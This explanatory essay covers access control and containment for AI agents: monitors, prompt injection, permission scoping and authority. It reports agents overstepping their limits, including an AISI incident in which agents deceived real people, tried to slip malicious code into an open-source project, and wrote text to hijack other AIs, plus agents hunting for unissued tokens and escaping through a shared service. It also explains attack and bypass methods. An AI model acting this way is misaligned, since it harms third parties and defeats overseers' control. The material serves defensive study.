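The claim is close to true by definition, since nobody can use what they don't have. But someone has to check that the agent lacks the credential and has no substitute for it. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched configuration files for access tokens nobody had given it. An agent may also find another program that holds the credential and will use it on request, as Hardy's compiler did for its customer. Noyan is more careful about a specific case, writing that an agent without permission to make web requests loses "the most straightforward" way to send data out over the web.

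### Kairos, a monitor around the whole agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that nobody can inspect or modify. The agent runs inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The monitor sits outside it and controls the channels to the working folder, the network and the user's terminal. Many other systems check the agent's declared tool calls, so they can miss what happens when the agent writes a script and runs it. At Kairos's boundary, tool calls and scripts both arrive as file operations and network requests, which the monitor can check without identifying their source.

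Hempel and colleagues call the resulting guarantees confinement. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, and none becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside observes it. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile. Kairos is therefore a direct attempt to satisfy the premise that every effect passes through the monitor.

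They also assume that the monitored channels are the only ways out, and that the host computer, the isolation layer and the monitor all work correctly. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer must not collude with the attacker, because Kairos logs traffic to those servers but lets it through. The threat model excludes covert channels, denial of service and escape from the virtual machine. It also excludes harm done by the text of the agent's answer, such as a wrong dose in an answer to a nurse.

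Monitors usually have to allow or refuse an action immediately, often before it is clear whether the action is harmful. In the team's example, an agent sets up a code repository by following an online guide, which tells it to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits a change. Many honest guides include such a step. Kairos saves the script to a staged copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and the agent continues working. When the agent commits a change, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the transmission, and Kairos discards the script.

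It can also hold some network requests and give the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the decision has to come before the request goes out. An earlier theoretical paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Hempel and colleagues point out that such monitors can enforce strictly more policies than monitors that can only let a run continue or stop it.

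Kairos refuses any effect that a rule forbids. It releases any other effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the destination is cleared to receive the data. The remaining effects go to an oracle, which can be a person or a second language model. The oracle can release these effects, but it can't overturn a refusal.

The team tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. Without a defence, attackers achieved their goal in 47.0% of cases. With Kairos they did so in 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before (85.1% against 82.7%). When the team replaced the oracle with a rule that refused everything undecided, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. In another test, with GPT-4o-mini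 as the agent, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. This succeeded in 8.8% of cases, against 52.4% for an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to act on a document, and the oracle took the document's instructions as the user's own.

The experiments measured how often Kairos releases something it shouldn't, and the results are good. They didn't test confinement, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory and the researchers connected their monitor to the simulated tool calls, so there was no virtual machine boundary for an agent to attack.

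A low attack rate does not put an upper limit on harm either. The researchers wrote no forbidding rules for these tests, because such rules would have reflected their knowledge of the attacks. Without those rules, an attacker who completely fooled the oracle could get any undecided effect released, so the worst case includes every undecided effect. To limit the worst case, an owner must either write rules that forbid specific effects or refuse all undecided ones and accept that the agent will fail at many ordinary tasks.

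A hostile agent can also get around the checks on where data came from. Kairos traces data by matching text, so it misses a password that the agent has encoded before sending. Hempel and colleagues claim only confinement against an agent that does this on purpose, which means that the monitor still allows or blocks every effect, but some of those decisions may be wrong.

### Agents that can break the monitor

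The formula doesn't include the agent's reasoning, but the agent's abilities affect whether the premises are true. The monitor is software, and the agent has to be able to send it requests. If the agent finds a flaw in the monitor or in the virtual machine, $T(R)$ no longer describes what the agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises this doubt about whether any guard will hold, drawing on *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). The doubt is serious for anyone who worries about highly capable agents, because they are the most likely to get out.

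Evidence suggests that common forms of confinement are too weak. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a test from the firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded so often that the tester considered it settled that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The tester's explanation was that such a machine has too many features to attack, including the virtual display. A stripped-down microVM like the one in Kairos should have fewer, but that doesn't mean it would contain such an agent.

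Suppose the payment agent has a one in 10,000 chance each day of breaking through its monitor, and could then do ten million euros of damage. The expected loss from a breakout is 1,000 euros a day, twice the most the agent could lose through permitted payments. Lowering the payment limit further would help little. The owner would do better to harden the monitor or move the agent somewhere a breakout could do less damage.

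OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out through a shared package service that could send internet requests on their behalf. This was a failure of complete mediation.

The systems researchers reply that containment needs better implementation, with a boundary that covers every shared service and indirect route. They also argue that explicit policies are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. An engineer can trace a refusal to a stated rule, and a narrowed policy still excludes everything it excluded before, provided that enforcement remains correct and unchanged. A new restriction that needs complicated new code in the monitor could introduce a flaw.

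The reply concedes that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services. It also offers no settled method for safely adjusting a policy as an agent's needs change during a task. It requires the monitor to withstand a hostile agent but doesn't show that any existing monitor would withstand the most capable models.

The defensible claim is therefore that permissions limit harm whatever the agent decides, provided that it can't break the monitor. This narrower claim is still useful to an overseer who can't read the agent's reasoning, because testers can attack the monitor directly, using capable agents of their own, and learn something about its strength without knowing what the deployed agent wants. They can't prove that the monitor has no remaining flaws.

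The disagreement is partly between AI safety and computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents of 2026 as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between the two fields.

Green also raises a problem that can arise even when the monitor works. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green considers personal agents that run in separate sandboxes but exchange email and share documents. If a planted instruction hijacks one agent and makes it pass the instruction on, the next agent may do the same, and the instruction can spread like a computer worm. Each agent might send only messages that its own policy allows. The owner of the first agent would have to include in $h(\sigma)$ the damage done by all the others, although $R$ contains none of their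 permissions.

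## The difference between what an agent is permitted and what it can cause

An agent that spreads a planted instruction to other people's agents, as in Green's example, may have permission only to send email. It can still cause files to be deleted on a computer it has no access to, if an agent there reads the message and obeys. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permission is what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority is the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

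In one example, a program called Alice has permission to read a system's password file, and a program called Bob doesn't. But Alice also has permission to send messages to Bob, and if Alice sends him copies of the file, Bob has authority to read it. Neither program breaks a rule. A table of access rights doesn't show Bob's authority, because it depends on both who holds which permissions and what Alice does.

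Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) restate the distinction for agents in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. They define a permission as an authorised operation paired with a resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. An agent's effective authority at a given moment covers every operation it can get the surrounding system to carry out on any resource, whether it acts directly or uses a credential or tool server (a program that offers tools to the agent and carries out its calls) that it can reach. A clerk who pays every invoice an agent forwards extends its authority just as a program would, although neither definition mentions people.

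A list of permissions therefore understates what an agent can do whenever something else will act for it. An agent may have permission only to read a project folder and run commands, but if that folder contains an access token for a cloud account, the agent can access the account too. A tool server may use an administrator's token for every request, or be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the component issuing credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, whereas an owner needs to know everything the agent can cause.

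Effective authority can also grow while an agent's permissions stay the same. If a colleague sets up a script that runs any program saved to a shared folder, every agent that can write to the folder can now run programs. Removing permissions never makes the worst case worse in a fixed setting, but other people keep changing the setting.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to find an upper limit on authority. The cautious way is based only on who can access or communicate with whom, and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. Whether a program can cause a given effect is then either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The other way also accounts for how some of the programs behave. For example, if an agent can send messages only to a mail gateway, and the gateway's code forwards mail only to staff, the agent can't reach outsiders by that route, although the answer based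 on connections alone would be "maybe". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later gave formal definitions of these limits for a small programming language.

The tighter limit requires knowing what the program in the middle will do. An engineer can find this out for a gateway by reading its code, but reading a language model's code doesn't show what the model will pass on. If the program in the middle is another agent with opaque reasoning, its owner has to use the cautious limit and assume that it might relay anything.

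### A token for every repository

Parkinson and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through a tool server. A user asks it to summarise the open issues of one repository (a project's files and discussions). The assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository. But the user has logged it in with an older kind of access token, which lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in any repository the user can access.

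In a later version of the example, the user works with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool works on every repository, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two. About 800 of the combinations can change something. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. In this example, GitHub cannot detect that a request to change a private repository came during a summarising task.

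Even the figure of 2,000 leaves out what other programs will do. Many repositories run automated workflows when somebody changes the code, for example to test it or publish a new version. These workflows have their own credentials, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. An agent that can edit the code may be able to set off a workflow that publishes software to the project's users, although the token doesn't grant permission to publish.

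Researchers reported an attack that exploited this excess authority. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A newer kind of token, restricted to reading that public repository, would have prevented this. But the same token would be too restrictive if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or to work on another repository.

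### What an internet connection allowed at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case where one broad permission allowed far more than the institute had in mind. In July 2026, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents worked inside virtual machines that isolated them from the institute's other systems, but they had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

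In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and wrote text intended to take over other AI systems. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

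No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network restrictions, but not by the agents' behaviour, given that those restrictions and the filters were missing.

AISI gave the agents a network connection but no GitHub account. Many websites will open an account for anyone who asks, so the connection let an agent acquire permissions that AISI had never granted. The agent did not have permission to change the open-source project, but it tried to get the change made by deceiving the maintainer, who did. Its connections did not rule out altering the project, and only the maintainer's caution prevented it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

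Agents also expanded what other agents could do. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, but these were not nine independent decisions, since some of the agents used what others had left.

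AISI is cautious about what the agents were trying to do. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods, although agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. It had not specifically told them to avoid using the internet in this way. It also can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

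These caveats matter a great deal for judging whether Mythos 5 is misaligned, but less for judging its effective authority, because the connection would have carried the same messages whatever the agent believed about the recipients.

The agents needed permission to download certain tools, but they got permission to exchange data with the whole internet. AISI already had fine-grained network controls for its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Permission to reach only a list of approved download sites would be much narrower, provided that none of the sites forwards requests elsewhere, as the package service in the Hugging Face incident did.

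### Three properties that are dangerous together

Checking permissions one at a time can miss the danger, because permissions that are reasonable separately may be harmful in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
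- the ability to communicate externally

The GitHub assistant gets all three from one tool server. It can read private repositories, read public issues that anyone can write, and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that everyone can see if the repository is public. An attacker writes an issue telling the agent to copy private code into a pull request. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this attack.

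Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom offers all three. Willison describes the ways a tool might send data out as almost limitless, since any tool that can request a web page or load an image can send data out in the request, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and broadens it. Within a session, an agent should do no more than two of these things: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

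For the GitHub assistant, an owner could remove A by showing it only issues written by trusted colleagues, or remove B by giving it a token with no access to private repositories or other sensitive systems. The remaining option is to control C, for example by having a person approve each pull request. The two rules give different answers once the assistant's access changes:

| What the assistant can do without supervision | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
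|---|---|---|
| Read public issues, read private code, open public pull requests | Data theft possible | Not allowed |
| Read public issues, change the public code that runs a company's website | No data to steal | Not allowed |
| Read public issues, post anywhere on the internet, no sensitive access | No data to steal | Allowed |
| Read and change private code, with no text from outsiders | No attacker's text | Allowed |

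The second row shows why Meta's version is broader. A planted instruction could make the assistant sabotage the website without stealing anything, and the trifecta covers only theft. In his *Prompt injection* series, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's addition of changing state for this reason.

He soon objected to the third row, because an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can't affect anything that matters to its user's security. Meta still changed the label on the combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

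AISI's agents show why the objection has force. They read the open web, could post to it, and were isolated from the institute's other systems, which is close to the third row. Most of what they put at risk belonged to strangers. Meta's examples of acceptable designs include a research assistant that fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses from an isolated browser. Those abilities would be enough to open accounts on many websites and start writing to people.

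The fourth row doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker. An agent that sees only trusted text can still delete the wrong repository, and Meta says its rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A misaligned agent could also cause harm without an outsider's instruction. An overseer who can't inspect an agent's reasoning could account for this risk by treating A as always present and allowing the agent only one of B and C. The agent could then read private files but not change or send anything, or act on the world without sensitive access. This is much stricter than Meta intended and would require supervision for most of what people want assistants to do.

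The system also has to track the properties over time. Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into their proposed system and make the properties "sticky", so that a session keeps every property it has ever had. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a planted issue hijacks the GitHub assistant. The assistant gains access to one private repository a minute and, after four minutes, asks for permission to open a public pull request. The system refuses. It later withdraws access to the private repositories but still refuses a second request, because the private code may remain in the assistant's context.

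Meta is more lenient in that it allows an agent to start with web access and then, in the same session, switch to reading internal systems with communication disabled. Messages the agent sent before reading anything private can't contain what it read afterwards. Under the sticky rule, the session would still count as able to communicate, so the system would refuse the switch. The sticky rule gives some protection if the agent has left something running that can still send data, but it also blocks harmless work. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that someone moving private code into a public repository would need an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the material before a new session receives it.

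The hijacked assistant in the simulation held eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. Parkinson and colleagues describe their limit on elevated access as a limit on exposure, not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. The system kept the code from getting out by refusing to open a pull request, but it would have allowed the request if somebody had wrongly labelled the pull request tool as having no external channel.

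### Narrowing access as an agent passes it on

An agent with a large task may start sub-agents and give each a part of it. The simplest way to give them access is to share the parent's token, but this gives each sub-agent all of the parent's permissions. Capabilities allow a parent to pass on less than it has. Miller and Shapiro treat read-only access to a file as access to a separate object, a facet, which accepts only requests to read the file. A parent that can read and write a repository could create a facet that only lists the repository's issues and give it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can pass on the facet or make a narrower one, but can't turn it back into the original capability. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can gain access only from something that already has it.

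The parent has to change what it gives the sub-agent, as two Unix commands show. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user could name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell, which interprets the user's commands, opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it doesn't need it. A sub-agent that receives a repository's name and the user's token is like `cp`, because it gets a name along with authority that extends beyond the thing named. If the parent instead gave it a tool that works only on that repository, the sub-agent, like `cat`, wouldn't need the rest of the user's authority.

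Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Suppose a parent agent delegates a task to a sub-agent that has only the facet that lists issues, and one of the issues contains a planted instruction to delete the repository. The sub-agent can't delete anything, but its summary goes into the parent's context. If the summary repeats the instruction, the parent may delete the repository. The sub-agent's permissions are as narrow as the task allows, but its authority still includes whatever the parent would do after reading its answer.

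### Counting everyone who influenced an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, deal with this by making an action's permission depend on everyone whose information influenced it. They call these people and agents principals. If $X$ is the set of principals behind a proposed action, and $P(u,a)$ means that principal $u$ may perform action $a$, then the permitted actions are

$$\text{Permitted}(X) = \{a : P(u,a) \text{ for every } u \in X\}$$

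This is the intersection of what each principal may do, so adding a principal can remove actions from the set but never add any:

$$X \subseteq Y \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Permitted}(Y) \subseteq \text{Permitted}(X)$$

In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. The agent may do so only if Ava and Ben both have permission to update the record. If a stranger wrote the report, the system refuses, without having to decide whether the report contains an attack. This is a precise version of the rule that David C repeated, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. It also tracks several parties at once.

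The order of work matters under this rule. An agent that reads a stranger's document and then tries to change Ava's calendar will be refused, but it could change the calendar first and read the document afterwards. Reordering doesn't help if Ava wants the agent to act on the document and the stranger has no permission for that action. The agent then can't do it autonomously.

Conflux also has a design for delegation. Ava could authorise Ben to perform one action, perhaps on one resource. The system would record the grant, which could expire or be revoked but could never exceed Ava's own authority. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have checked this design on small formal models, but the running system does not allow delegation.

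They prove that, under stated conditions, the system carries out an action only if every principal that influenced it has permission for it. They call the accurate recording of every influence the most contestable of these conditions. In their example, an attacker who controls a message gateway passes on a genuine message from one trusted person and suppresses a conflicting message from another. The record lists the author of the delivered message but not the attacker, whose choice may have determined what the agent did. The proof also doesn't cover agents that delegate to, observe or collude with one another, so it doesn't establish that the parent in the earlier example is safe. Their benchmark runs involved only reading and therefore didn't test whether the system blocks harmful changes.

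A principal may also misuse its own authority. If Ava's request is the only recorded influence, the agent can do anything Ava may do, including things she never asked for. Conflux removes the extra authority a stranger gains by influencing Ava's agent, but an agent with a harmful aim of its own still has all of Ava's authority.

### Permissions spread over several agents

Suppose one agent reads public issues, another reads private code, and a third posts on the web. Each has only one of the three dangerous properties, but if the first can send instructions to the second, and the second can send text to the third, the group has all three. Parkinson and colleagues' method would catch this when the agents come from the same parent, because sub-agents share the parent's record of sticky properties. They leave open how to catch it when the agents have different owners.

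Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for such combinations before anyone runs the agents. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions, since an agent that delegates a task usually gets an answer back. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, has permission to do:

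$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to agent $V$, and each agent counts as reachable from itself. Conflux takes an intersection to decide what to allow, while Parisel takes a union to estimate what could happen if nothing stopped the agents from using each other's permissions.

To keep the diagram manageable, the method draws an arrow only if the resources involved are far enough apart in the company's hierarchy. The distance between two resources is

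$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and $F$ is a factor between 1 and 2 for how sensitive they are. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between sensitive resources in the two divisions is $1.75 \times \frac{1}{8} \approx 0.219$. The example sets the threshold for drawing an arrow at exactly this value, and limits the spread of any single agent's effective autonomy to 0.5.

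In one pair of agents in the example, a requester asks for the release of a resource and supplies evidence, and an approver reads the evidence and decides. Each has a spread of about 0.219, so a review of individual agents would pass both. But the requester can influence the approver through the evidence it writes, and the approver controls what the requester gets. Parisel's method flags this as a possible manipulation of the decision. It also flags cases where an approver can influence the agent whose access it approves, or where connected agents have access to areas the company wants to keep apart.

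A report of this kind is closer to Miller and Shapiro's "maybe" than to evidence of an attack. Being able to send text to an agent doesn't mean being able to command it. The method also does not represent time, so it may report a sequence of actions that could never occur, and it depends on a person having correctly listed the resources, the approvals and the channels between agents.

The threshold can also hide real problems. Suppose the requester and approver both worked only with resources in the Controls unit of Finance, at depth 3. The distance would be at most $1.75 \times \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.014$, far below the threshold, so the method would draw no arrow between them and would not report that the requester was supplying the evidence for its own approval. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary access controls. A company could lower the threshold to catch them, but it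 would then have to review many more pairs of agents that merely work in the same department.

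## Choosing the fewest permissions that let a task finish

Parisel's method and the Rule of Two can both be used to find problems in a set of permissions, but somebody has to choose the set first. The principle of least privilege is to grant only what the task needs, though with an agent, nobody may know what that is until the agent is halfway through the task.

### Why phone permissions don't carry over

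A phone app usually does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can pick the matching permissions from the operating system's list and ask the user to approve them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no developer who knows its jobs in advance. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the system has to predict from it which tools and data the agent will need.

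A user's request may not specify most of the permissions a task needs. An agent asked to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" may need the calendar, the mailbox and a payment card, and may discover only after reading the airline's email that it also needs a passport number. The airline's website may then give new instructions for changing a booking, which the agent has to follow to finish the job. Web browsers handle outside code by tracking which site each script came from and restricting what it can do. An agent's context has no equally reliable record of where an instruction came from, and no dependable way to restrict what that instruction can do.

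Phones prompt the user for permission either when an app is installed or when it first needs something. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why neither suits an agent. Prompting at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what the app will use. Prompting at the moment of need works for an app that needs little more than the user's location, but an agent may need a dozen pieces of information for one request, and a prompt for each would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

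Governments and developers in several countries now broadly agree on a version of least privilege for agents. An agent should have only the access that its current task and context require, and this access should change as the task does. If the agent needs more, somebody should explicitly authorise it then, rather than grant broad permissions at deployment.

### Scopes, resources and arguments

Many online services already divide access into scopes, each of which allows a set of operations. They do this through OAuth, a standard that lets people connect a program to an account without giving it their password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to find the least access that covers an agent's plan.

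The agent starts with no permissions and submits a list of the calls it intends to make. A solver outside the model then picks the cheapest set of scopes that allows them all. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the solver picks scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ covers } e} x_v \ge 1 \;\text{ for every planned call } e$$

where $\text{cost}(v)$ is the number of methods that the scope allows.

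Taking the narrowest scope for each call can grant too much when scopes overlap. Suppose an agent plans two calls. A separate four-method scope covers each call, and a third scope of five methods covers both. Choosing call by call gives the agent eight methods, whereas the solver gives it five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

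The user then refuses the scopes or approves them for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that the granted scopes allow. Zhu and colleagues tested it on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. When language models did the solver's job instead, proprietary ones achieved 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by only a few percent. The solver also found six existing connections between assistants and services that had more access than they needed.

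The agent writes the plan, and it may already have read an attacker's text by then. In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to add a deletion to the agent's plan. MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail, and the attack fails because the user sees that a reply shouldn't require full access. If the user had granted full access earlier in the session, the deletion would have gone through without a prompt. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks within a granted scope from their guarantee.

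The number of methods a scope allows is also a crude measure of access. In Google Calendar, the general scope for reading events allows fewer methods than the scope limited to events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope therefore ranks the general scope as narrower, although it may expose more people's appointments.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) sets permissions on individual resources instead. An application arranges its data in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and each permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. An agent might be allowed to read October 2026 and create events on October 15. If its user asked it to find room for a meeting, it couldn't delete an existing event, because permission to create events doesn't include permission to change or delete them.

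Before each call, the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A subtracts those the agent has permission to use and refuses the call if any are left. For example, if the call needs October 14 to 16 and the agent has permission only for the 14th and 15th, AC4A refuses it. The same permissions apply to an agent that uses a web browser, if the application has matched the parts of its pages to the tree.

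The application's developer writes the tree and the matching code, and the user grants permissions through a dashboard. A mistake by either can cause harm. If the developer's code classifies a deletion as a read, any agent with read access can delete. Even a correct permission may reveal more than the user expects. For example, an agent that can see only this week's events can learn that one marked "weekly" will also take place next week. Sharma and Grossman's evidence is two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These show that the method can work on real services, but not how often ordinary users would grant the right permissions.

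An agent with only the tools and account access it needs can still pay the wrong person. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined how three toolkits for building agents handle a model's tool calls. (A "capability gate" here is a list of available tools, not an unforgeable token.) LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit all limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. Stripe's public code, for example, passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's servers may check more. Developers can also add their own checks.

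In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on an approved list. ScopeGate also blocks tools that aren't named in its policy, amounts above a limit, and payments without a key that prevents them from running twice. If a check produces an error, ScopeGate blocks the call.

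An early version of the monitor refused any amount greater than the ceiling but allowed a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for the result of an invalid calculation. NaN is never greater than anything, so the check didn't catch it. The corrected version refused all 48 attacks in a fixed set. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a language model that saw the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to find a way through. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten calls are too few to estimate reliably how often it would wrongly refuse one. A monitor that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still have about a one in twenty chance of allowing all ten.

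The operator writes ScopeGate's policy, and Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model output should influence it, even at the drafting stage. An agent that reads an attacker's invoice can propose paying the attacker's account but can't add it to the approved list. It can't add a genuine new supplier either, so someone has to do that by hand. The ceiling applies to each payment, so an owner who wants a daily limit, like the 500 euros in the earlier example, needs another rule.

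### Policies that follow the task

ScopeGate's policy stays fixed during a conversation, so it has to cover everything the agent might be asked to do. Progent, a 2025 system that Parkinson and colleagues describe briefly, narrows an agent's policy automatically but expands it only with approval. This is sensible because removing permissions can't make the worst case worse in a fixed setting. If Progent narrows the policy too far, the user loses time while the agent requests a permission back, but a mistaken expansion could do much more harm.

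Noyan's proposal to issue credentials task by task relies on a classifier that reads a task's description and predicts which permissions the task will need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the design on 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 500 of the tasks and predicted the permissions for the other 100.

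Noyan decided before running the experiments that a setting should be deployed only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were necessary, was at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915 but withheld a necessary permission from 21% of tasks.

After seeing six examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, granted too few permissions for 11% of tasks in the main comparison and unnecessary permissions for 42%. The small classifier's rates were 21% and 23%. Which is better depends on whether a company would rather deal with interrupted work or unused credentials.

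In the study, department limits and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the "attack surface". Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31, and compared what the system withheld with a company where every agent holds all of them. Department limits alone removed 27.9%, so most of the reduction came from having the classifier look at the task. But the measure also gives credit for withholding permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

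The design's rules against risky pairs of permissions changed nothing while the small classifier worked, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would have used only one of the two permissions. For instance, an analyst's agent lost web access even for tasks that involved no files, because its department could also read uploaded files. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

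The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the classifier's excess grants. Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't fix this, because the permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and proposes splitting it by sensitivity. That would bring the design closer to AC4A's permissions for individual resources, but would make more work for whoever defines them.

### Elastic least privilege

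If an agent can borrow access during a task and return it afterwards, the system doesn't have to predict at the start everything the agent will need. Parkinson and colleagues call their design for this "elastic least privilege". The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most the agent may hold without a change of policy. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which rules out certain operations and combinations altogether.

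Within these limits, a component outside the model grants the agent temporary permissions, called leases. In one example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. It ends early if the agent returns the permission or uses up its budget.

Borrowed permissions use up the budget for as long as the agent holds them. Each has a power $w_g$, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The cost per minute at time $t$ is

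$$\rho_t = s_t \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where the sum covers every permission on lease. The factor $h_g$ is at least 1 and is higher for an agent that has made other requests recently, so a burst of requests quickly becomes expensive. The factor $s_t$ depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If it already has a fraction $\phi$ of the properties in the combination, then

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

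The example uses the three properties from the Rule of Two. $s_t$ is 1.5 when a session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, no matter how much of the budget is left. Because these properties stay with the session, returning a permission lowers the sum but not $s_t$.

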